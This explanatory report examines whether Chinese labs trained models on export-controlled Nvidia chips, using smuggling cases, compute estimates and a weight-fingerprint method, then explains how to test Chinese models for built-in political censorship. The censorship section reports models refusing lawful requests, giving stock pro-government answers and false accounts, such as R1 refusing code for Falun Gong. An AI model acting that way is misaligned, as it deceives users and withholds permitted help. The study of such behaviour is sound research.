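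Loan and lease filings, if accurate, can connect a particular lab with particular machines, which customs totals cannot. According to Chinese financing filings that Bloomberg found and Grunewald summarised, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, owned by a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings, which contain only what the parties to the financing chose to declare.

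Prosecutors can draw on search warrants and seized messages, which journalists don't have. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro over a scheme in which a Southeast Asian middleman bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The prosecutors specified only $510 million worth as having reached China, though they also alleged that the middleman sent most of its servers there. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. No court has yet tested the prosecutors' allegations.

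A prosecution may seem to implicate a lab without showing that the lab received any chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, and local media linked the case to shipments of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Reuters attributed that link to the media, not to the charges. Deceiving a supplier about a server's destination can be a crime regardless of who receives the server.

### Megaspeed

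Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, shows how hard it can be to tell chip rental from chip smuggling. It bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. If the chips stayed where Megaspeed said they were, its business was probably legal.

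Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them later said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and located "substantially" all the chips, but it hasn't published how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

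The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's facilities with Singaporean officers that June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. Both the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed in November 2026 that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they lacked enough evidence of an offence by Megaspeed's then chief executive, though they believed she had misled them about her role. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with the American authorities and hired a US law firm to count its chips.

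A complete count of the chips would show whether any were smuggled, but it might not clear Megaspeed. If the company's ultimate parent is Chinese, renting out the chips may have broken the rules even if every one of them is in Malaysia. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership and found a complicated group of owners who may have ties to China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which makes the arrangement look less like an ordinary lease.

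### Cases that stalled

A lab may have smuggled chips even if the US government has not brought a case against it. Dozens of Commerce Department investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to the opening of CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026), quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators blamed interference by Lutnick and others and began passing cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

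The government kept prosecuting. In their November statement, the two departments said 17 people had been charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But if CBS's sources are right, the number of charges partly reflects events inside one department, so an outsider can't assume that officials investigated an uncharged company and found nothing. Officials can also be silent because an investigation is still going on. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years before it published this timeline.

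### How much of China's computing power is smuggled or rented?

Known cases account for only part of the smuggling, so several researchers have tried to estimate the total computing power smuggled into China. They measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

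Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guessed that investigators had detected around a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

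The other calculation started from dealers inside China. Newspapers had found 70 to 100 of them in 2024, and some described deals for hundreds or thousands of chips. Epoch AI multiplied ranges for the number of dealers and each dealer's yearly sales, then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, and got a total of about 700,000 chips. Dealers' accounts are good evidence that a market exists, but dealers may inflate their sales to impress customers, and two dealers could be describing the same shipment to a reporter.

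Nearly nine tenths of the total also comes from two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000). Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China, but it published before Nvidia said it had found substantially all of the chips. If Nvidia is right, the total falls to about 171,000.

Other estimates are similar, partly because they share assumptions. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald was one of the two people who developed the CNAS model. Epoch AI took much of its dealer calculation from that model, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk based another estimate on the CNAS figure. Because the three estimates are not independent, their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

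In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. Other published figures allow a rough check. Epoch AI's comparison of known smuggling with legal supply implies that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million for rentals. Using the lowest rental figure, smuggled and rented chips make up 53 percent of the total with Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and 44 percent with its lowest.

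So "almost half" is reasonable, but it is at the bottom of the range that the rental estimates allow. If Chinese customers rented 9 million H100-equivalents, the share would be almost 90 percent, which is hard to believe because they would be using nearly half of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's whole supply, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Cloud companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how much they rent to Chinese customers, but they don't. Outsiders also can't divide any of these totals among DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other labs.

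### Huawei's chips and the view from space

Outsiders can use satellite images to estimate how much computing a site might hold. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how many it can run. Cottier and Bye identified the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat they could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They excluded the campus's northern zone, where similar buildings had far fewer cooling towers.

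Images showed which buildings were running. Some contained coloured ghosts of the rooftop fan blades, which appear when the fans are moving, and one showed what looked like water vapour over a cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) counts three of the four buildings as operational by August 2026, using about 170 megawatts with an allowance for empty racks.

Satellite images don't show which chips a building holds, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each one held the Ascend chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimated roughly 105,000 of the 910C model and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is far below the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has about 14 times the computing power of the central estimate. The assumption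 about chips is fairly safe here because Huawei owns the site. At a data centre whose owner is unknown, the same images would fit either Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia ones, and they wouldn't show whose models run there.

Most of the evidence about DeepSeek's own use of Huawei chips comes from DeepSeek. When it released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that it had done some of the training on them. Training could mean the huge pretraining run or the lighter work afterwards, and Huawei did not specify which in its announcement. According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors that July, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to around 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips.

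Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that that many chips, running mostly the smaller V4-Flash, could process perhaps 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's paid services appeared to need 3 to 10 trillion, so the chips could plausibly serve most of its customers and do much of its post-training. Cunningham found no proof that DeepSeek had pretrained V4 on Huawei chips and thought it still appeared to reserve Nvidia hardware for its most important runs. An Nvidia GB300 does the work of about eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips in training, compared with three to five in answering users.

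Chinese companies can pretrain a large model on domestic chips, if Meituan's account is accurate. The food-delivery company said it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. It didn't name the type, but said each chip had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham therefore ruled out the Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and concluded that Meituan used the 64-gigabyte 910B or something similar. The computation would have taken such a cluster about 33 days, and Cunningham judged the claim feasible.

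In its latest claim, reported by TechNode in December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash. This fits Cunningham's estimate, but customers can't see which chips process their prompts. The claim also doesn't cover which chips DeepSeek used to train the model.

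## Reading the chip type from published model weights

Customs records and anonymous officials can link a lab to a type of chip only indirectly, and many developers never name their chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* covers the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site. For more than 40 percent of them, it found no public sign of which chips the developer had used for training.

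On 12 November 2026, Will DePue published an analysis of model weights, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue is a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group, according to Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*. He concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had started six recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Officials and journalists had already alleged this about DeepSeek and Moonshot, but without technical evidence.

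### How a chip leaves a trace

A model's weights start out as pseudorandom numbers, which the computer calculates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. A large model needs billions of these numbers, so the chip divides the work among many threads that run in parallel.

The number of threads depends on the chip. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that PyTorch, the software DePue examined, uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores when the job is large enough. (Nvidia calls these cores streaming multiprocessors.) Hopper and Blackwell chips have different numbers of cores:

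| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The seed determines a separate list of random numbers for each thread. In a simplified picture, thread 1 puts its first number in position 1, thread 2 puts its first number in position 2, and so on through the last thread. Thread 1 then puts its second number in the next free position. On a Hopper chip, that is position 270,337. On a B200, which uses more threads, another thread fills position 270,337, and thread 1's second number goes in position 303,105. Even with the same seed, the two chips therefore put different numbers in each position from 270,337 onwards.

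Each expert in DeepSeek's V3 has tables of about 14.7 million numbers each. If a Hopper chip and a B200 each filled such a table with random numbers in a single operation, starting from the same seed, fewer than 2 percent of the positions would hold the same number.

Training then changes most of the weights a lot but barely changes others. For example, if a model has a row of numbers for a word that never appears in its training text, that row stays close to its starting values. DePue found that even the weights that change a lot keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values.

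*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also found that training doesn't erase every trace of a model's starting point. The researchers started small models built like Alibaba's Qwen from different seeds, trained them on about 10 billion tokens, and could still match each trained model to its own starting version. This makes DePue's premise more plausible but is not a close test of it, because DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 3,000 times as much text and the paper did not try to identify chips.

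### Searching for the seed and the layout

DePue didn't know the seeds or the thread counts, so he had a computer try combinations of the two. For each combination, it worked out where each starting value would have landed and compared the result with the published weights. A correct seed with the wrong thread count gives a poor match because most of the starting values land in the wrong positions. He then tested the best combination, without adjusting it, on weights he had left out of the search.

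Someone who tries enough combinations will eventually find a good match by luck, and DePue tried about 6 trillion. He measured each match in standard deviations, or sigma, which express how far a result stands above ordinary random variation. The chance that one unrelated combination reaches x sigma is roughly e^(−x²/2). Among N combinations, about N × e^(−x²/2) should therefore reach it by luck. Setting this number to one gives the best lucky match to expect:

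x ≈ √(2 ln N) = √(2 × ln(6 × 10¹²)) ≈ 7.7

DePue's own figure is about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest test he reported reached 20. Even at 20 sigma, the formula predicts fewer than 10⁻⁷⁰ chance matches in the whole search.

Sigma values can be this large because a comparison can include so many weights. The sigma value of a correlation is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of values compared. A correlation of 1 percent would be too weak to detect across a hundred weights, but across 25 million it gives 50 sigma. A nearly perfect copy of 1.9 million starting values would give about 1,385 sigma.

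The sigma values rule out chance, but they would be just as high if another chip produced the same layout as Blackwell, or if DePue had matched the wrong layout to a chip. He needed other tests to check those possibilities.

### Tests on known models and real chips

DePue applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the model matched the 152-core layout.

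Getting all 24 models right is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong one time in ten would still do this about 8 percent of the time. The test is also less informative about Blackwell if most of the 24 models came from Hopper chips, since a method biased towards Hopper would have done well on those.

The tests on physical chips are more convincing. DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and tried to recreate 469 rows of starting values from DeepSeek's V4-Flash. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 461 rows matched with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those were bit-for-bit identical. An H100 could not reproduce them. DePue also rented a GB200 and recreated all 13 surviving rows of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

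Hundreds of rows would be very unlikely to match bit for bit unless DePue had found the right seed and layout. Jones (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* that PyTorch doesn't promise identical results from the same seed across platforms or versions. An exact match therefore means that DePue's software also behaved like DeepSeek's. He did not run a physical test for the other four models, so the evidence for those is purely statistical.

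### Which labs switched to Blackwell

All four labs moved from Hopper to Blackwell between one model and a later one:

| Lab | Latest model with a full Hopper match | Models with a Blackwell match |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash, on B200 or B300 (April 2026); V4-Pro, on GB200 or GB300 (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1 Pro (November 2026), both on GB200 or GB300 |
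| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3, on B200 or B300 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash, on GB200 or GB300 (October 2026) |

The six Blackwell models may come from only five training runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3, so it may be K3 with more post-training. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, appeared six weeks before K3. Moonshot built it on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. If that reading is right, Moonshot had access to two types of Blackwell system by the summer of 2026. DeepSeek must also have had access to two types, since V4-Flash and V4-Pro have different layouts.

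DeepSeek reportedly did some of V4's training on Huawei chips, but both V4 models seem to have started training on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek could have used Huawei chips for later stages, but the Nvidia start fits Cunningham's view that it still kept Nvidia chips for its most important runs. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives a similar best guess, that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones.

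The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. These companies may still have had Blackwell chips, because a new model built on old weights keeps the old trace, as most of Kimi K2.7-Code does. DePue's method also needs published weights, so it cannot work on a closed model like Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

A Hopper match doesn't show that a lab obeyed the export rules, because the H800 has the same layout as the H100 SXM, which American rules have barred from export to China since 2022. DeepSeek's V3 matches the company's account of training on H800s, but it would look the same if DeepSeek had used the H100s that SemiAnalysis and Reuters' sources say it owned.

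DePue found no Nvidia trace in Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which is consistent with the company's claim to have trained the model on domestic chips. This is weak support, because a model trained on Nvidia chips would also show no trace if the lab had removed it.

### How many chips did the labs use?

The trace identifies a type of chip but not how many were used. DePue estimated the numbers separately. He calculated the total operations in each training run with the usual formula, then divided by the speed of a Blackwell chip at 35 percent utilization. To get from there to a number of chips, he assumed that most runs lasted two to three months and that V4-Flash took six to eight weeks.

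| Model | Lowest plausible number of Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Highest plausible number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If 2,250 chips did this in two and a half months, each performed about 660 trillion operations per second, which is nearly twice the rate of V3's H800s and plausible for a newer generation of chip. But DeepSeek hasn't said how long the pretraining took, and a run twice as long would have needed half as many chips.

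DePue tested his formula on DeepSeek's V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed. V3's chips ran at about 35 percent of their 16-bit peak, the utilization DePue assumed, and the run lasted about 55 days, near the bottom of his usual range. If he had assumed 20 percent utilization, he would have got roughly 3,600 chips. The check shows that the formula works when its assumptions are right, but outsiders don't know whether they are right for the Blackwell models.

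Outsiders know even less about the other labs' models. DeepSeek published how many tokens it trained on, but DePue had to estimate the number for the others, according to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*.

The published estimates also vary. Four days after publication, Antipov gave about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs (range 7,000 to 22,000). The best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. DePue has probably revised his numbers, and Antipov noted that he had little confidence in them.

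DePue priced the chips at about $70,000 each, based on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, for ByteDance's use, would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, buying the chips for the five runs would cost more than half a billion dollars, though a lab that rented them for a few months would have paid much less. DePue also thought the labs' total spending on restricted chips was likely in the billions, but his analysis falls well short of showing that, because the traces and size estimates cover only these runs.

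Smugglers or foreign data centres could easily have supplied chips in these quantities, so the size estimates don't help to show how the labs got them. Even if each Blackwell chip counts as three H100s, 9,250 of them equal about 28,000 H100s, or around 4 percent of the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025.

### What a Blackwell match does not prove

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* puts the finding more strongly than DePue did, since its full headline adds "using banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs". Owen noticed the same problem in TechCrunch's story. DePue's evidence concerns the moment when a lab created the starting weights. He thinks it supports, but doesn't prove, the conclusion that the lab also used Blackwell chips for training.

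DePue recreated part of Kimi K3's starting weights on a rented GB200, a Blackwell chip, without training anything. In principle, a lab could also generate the starting weights on one machine and then move them to a cluster of different chips for training. But a Chinese lab would have had little reason to choose a restricted American chip for the one step that leaves a trace. The lab probably did much of the training on Blackwell chips, though it could have used other chips alongside them.

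The weights don't show where the chips were, because a B300 leaves the same trace in Inner Mongolia as in Malaysia. The location makes a large legal difference. DePue knew of no reported licence for exporting Blackwell chips to China, so chips inside the country would probably have arrived illegally. Chips in a foreign data centre may have been legal to rent, depending on who owned them, but the weights don't show ownership either.

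White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). In February 2026, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. DePue's results make it more likely that both officials were right about the type of chip, but they are not evidence for either location.

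In *Jensen Huang is back*, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) expected the new American limits on overseas rentals to slow Chinese AI development. The limits came after the labs had released all six models, so the earlier, looser rules would have applied to the training.

### Could it have been an AMD chip?

DePue found one other chip that could have left the same traces. The MI300X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, can be set to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units. When he tried this, the chip reproduced both Blackwell layouts.

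He distinguished the two companies' chips by small differences in their results for one of the calculations. He found 377 values in V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips would give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which rules out AMD for that model. The other 14 values matched neither, but they are too few to change that conclusion.

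The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue still thinks AMD chips are very unlikely, because a lab would have had to configure an entire cluster in an unusual way that wastes part of every chip. Having used AMD chips wouldn't help the labs much anyway, since the MI300X is also restricted from export to China.

### How a lab could hide the trace

The method works best on labs that don't know about it. A lab that wanted to hide its Blackwell chips could generate the starting weights on an older chip or an ordinary processor, then copy them to the Blackwells. It could also write its own software for assigning the random numbers to positions. Either change would take very little effort compared with a training run, because a lab creates the starting weights only once.

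Removing the evidence after training is harder. A lab could overwrite the rows that training left untouched, which would remove the clearest evidence and prevent a bit-for-bit test on them. But faint traces might remain in the trained weights, which a lab can't replace without damaging the model. The official who spoke to Reuters in February expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its next model, presumably V4, but if DeepSeek tried, it missed this one.

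Now that DePue has published his method, a Hopper match will be weaker evidence in future models than in the ones he tested, because a lab could fake one with a single old H800. A Blackwell match will remain informative, since a Chinese lab has little to gain from faking one.

### Can others check the result?

DePue put scripts and selected rows of weights online so that others could repeat some of his comparisons. They cover five models, including DeepSeek's V3, so at least two of the six Blackwell models are missing. Jones stressed that publishing code is not independent replication. Antipov reported on 16 November that nobody had independently confirmed all the findings, and no detailed technical rebuttal or public explanation from the four labs seems to have appeared since.

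A proper replication would start from the complete weights on the labs' own download pages rather than the rows DePue selected. It would not need to repeat the search through 6 trillion combinations, because a researcher who already has the seed can test it by generating the starting values on a rented Blackwell chip and comparing them with the download. DePue once worked for a competitor of the Chinese labs, but this matters little because anyone who doubts the V4-Flash result can test it independently.

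## Testing models for built-in censorship

Outsiders can also use published weights to study what a lab trained its model not to discuss. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, users reported that it would not answer questions about Tiananmen Square and other subjects sensitive in China. Such refusals could come from the model's training, from a filter around the model, or from gaps in the text it learned from. American models also refuse some political requests, so researchers must compare the two carefully to find out what is peculiar to Chinese models.

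### What the Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 4, AI services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

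*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned these principles into required test scores. The provider tests the model on at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer, each set drawn from a larger question bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused everything about China would fail. Labs therefore have a reason to teach their models approved answers as well as refusals.

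In a further test, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks, such as incitement to subvert state power. TC260 defines the tested content as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a lab can't pass by adding a filter afterwards. Providers also need filters, for which TC260 recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It requires providers to take measures such as suspension against users who enter banned content three times in a row or five times in a day.

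*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, keeps the 90 percent threshold. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Ant Group helped draft it. Its suggested testing method uses question banks in every language the service supports, so a lab that follows it will also check its model's political answers in English.

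These rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, write that the 2023 measures require government approval of every Chinese model before release, but the measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public. A lab could in principle publish unrestricted weights for foreigners, but it would then have to train and maintain two versions.

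Pan and Xu also cite official figures showing that 238 AI services completed the required filing in 2024, so the rules are applied in practice. The rules give the labs a strong motive to censor, but outsiders can only find out what a particular lab did by testing its models.

### Is the censorship in the app or in the model?

The basic method is to ask the same question through the lab's app, through its paid interface and on a downloaded copy of the model running on an independent computer. If only the app blocks the question, the most likely cause is a filter in the app. If the downloaded copy also refuses, the lab's filters can't be the cause, because the copy runs without them.

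*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested a downloaded copy of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B on 10,030 questions about subjects sensitive in China, and it clearly refused only 13. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, so someone who tested only the website would have wrongly attributed that strictness to the model itself.

R1 censors its answers even when people download it and run it themselves. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike ran the raw R1 weights and asked for computer code. R1 refused 45 percent of the time when they said the code was for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In these cases, it often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its chain of thought, then refused in one line. There was no filter between the plan and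 the refusal, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

A paid interface can have its own filter, separate from the model. Some requests to Alibaba's Qwen return the error "data_inspection_failed" instead of an answer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts these errors as refusals. This is reasonable for measuring what users get, but it hides whether the model would have answered.

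Apps can also penalize users in ways that testers would not see by using the paid interface or examining the weights. Pan and Xu found that some prompts made Baidu's Ernie Bot close the conversation and erase it from the chat history. They also mention that accounts may be suspended after repeated blocked questions, which would fit TC260's rule.

The comparison works only if all three routes use the same version of the model with similar settings. DeepSeek's switch from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, for example, could look like a change in censorship. An app may also give the model hidden instructions or web search results, and an outside company that hosts the weights may add its own filter.

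Researchers can also look for censorship in a model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a tool that finds patterns present in one model but not another. The researchers used it to identify a "Chinese government alignment" pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 and in a DeepSeek-R1 model. They then strengthened or weakened the pattern in 17 steps while the model answered 30 neutrally worded questions, and had Claude rate the answers for censorship and agreement with Beijing. This is a more direct test than reading answers, because a change in the ratings would show that the pattern affects what the model writes.

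### Designing a fair test

A test for censorship should pair each sensitive question with a neutral one that is otherwise as similar as possible. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. If a model helps with a petition in Atlanta but not in Shanghai, general caution about petitions can't explain the difference.

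Testers also need models from other countries as controls. Naseh and colleagues examined an early public set of 1,156 prompts about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 censored many of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China, so a high refusal rate on this set was weak evidence of Chinese censorship.

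Test questions should cover well-known facts, because a model can't suppress something it never learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) therefore had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions, half broad and half targeted, about the best-known aspects of each of 12 subjects. Ignorance can also be mistaken for refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about political figures, found that its scoring sometimes counted "I don't know this person" as a refusal.

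Models can give different answers to the same question, so testers should ask it many times. Pan and Xu asked each of their 145 questions in 100 separate conversations. Repetition shows how consistently a model refuses a question, but it does not increase the number of questions tested.

Counting refusals alone can miss most of the censorship. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored. R1 openly refused only 2.7 percent of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

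A good test should score refusals, omissions, falsehoods and official phrasing separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this in part. Its automated judge labels each answer about Chinese politics as truthful, deceptive or a refusal, and rates how deceptive it is from 0 to 100. But a single deception score does not distinguish a model that leaves out a massacre from one that invents a different history.

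### A worked example

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked models to write social media posts promoting 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They worded each request in four ways, which made 200 prompts. Moonshot's paid interface blocked 55 of the 200 for Kimi K3, or 27.5 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives:

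0.275 ± 1.96 × √(0.275 × 0.725 / 200) ≈ 0.275 ± 0.062

If the 200 prompts were independent, the filter would be expected to block between 21 and 34 percent of similar prompts. They aren't independent, because they consist of 50 claims in four versions each. If the filter always treated the four versions of a claim alike, there would be only 50 separate observations, and the interval would widen to between 15 and 40 percent. The filter can't have been quite that consistent, because it blocked 55 prompts, which isn't a multiple of four. The right interval is probably somewhere between the two.

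The same numbers show that the filter accounts for only part of Kimi K3's low compliance. The model wrote the requested post for 24 percent of the critical prompts, or about 48 of them. The filter blocked 55, and for the remaining 97 or so the model itself refused, toned down the claim or avoided it. Even if Kimi had written posts for all 55 blocked prompts, it would have complied with only about 52 percent of the critical prompts, compared with 88 percent of prompts about neutral claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics.

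The gap between 88 and 24 percent is 64 points, with a confidence interval of 49 to 79 points if we cautiously count only 50 observations in each group, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. The filter explains some of the gap, but the model itself accounts for most of the lost answers. Since Moonshot published K3's weights, anyone with enough hardware could run the 55 blocked prompts on a downloaded copy to see how the model would have answered.

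### Chinese and foreign models compared

Pan and Xu's study, which the journal *PNAS Nexus* published in 2026, compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60 percent |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36 percent |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32 percent |
| ChatGLM (2023), a forerunner of today's GLM models | 10 percent |
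| The five GPT and Llama models (2023 and 2025) | 0 to 2.8 percent |

DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. All models sometimes get facts wrong, so only the difference of 12 to 16 points between DeepSeek and the GPT models might be due to censorship.

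Pan and Xu compiled their questions in June 2023 from events that China had censored on social media, Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. DeepSeek's 36 percent refusal rate is therefore for sensitive subjects, and it would probably be much lower for questions about China in general. Pan and Xu wrote the list a year and a half before R1 existed, so they did not choose the subjects to embarrass DeepSeek. When they looked at only the 30 least sensitive questions, Chinese and foreign models differed much less.

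ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least often. This is consistent with the rules having caused the censorship, but the evidence comes from one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain the difference.

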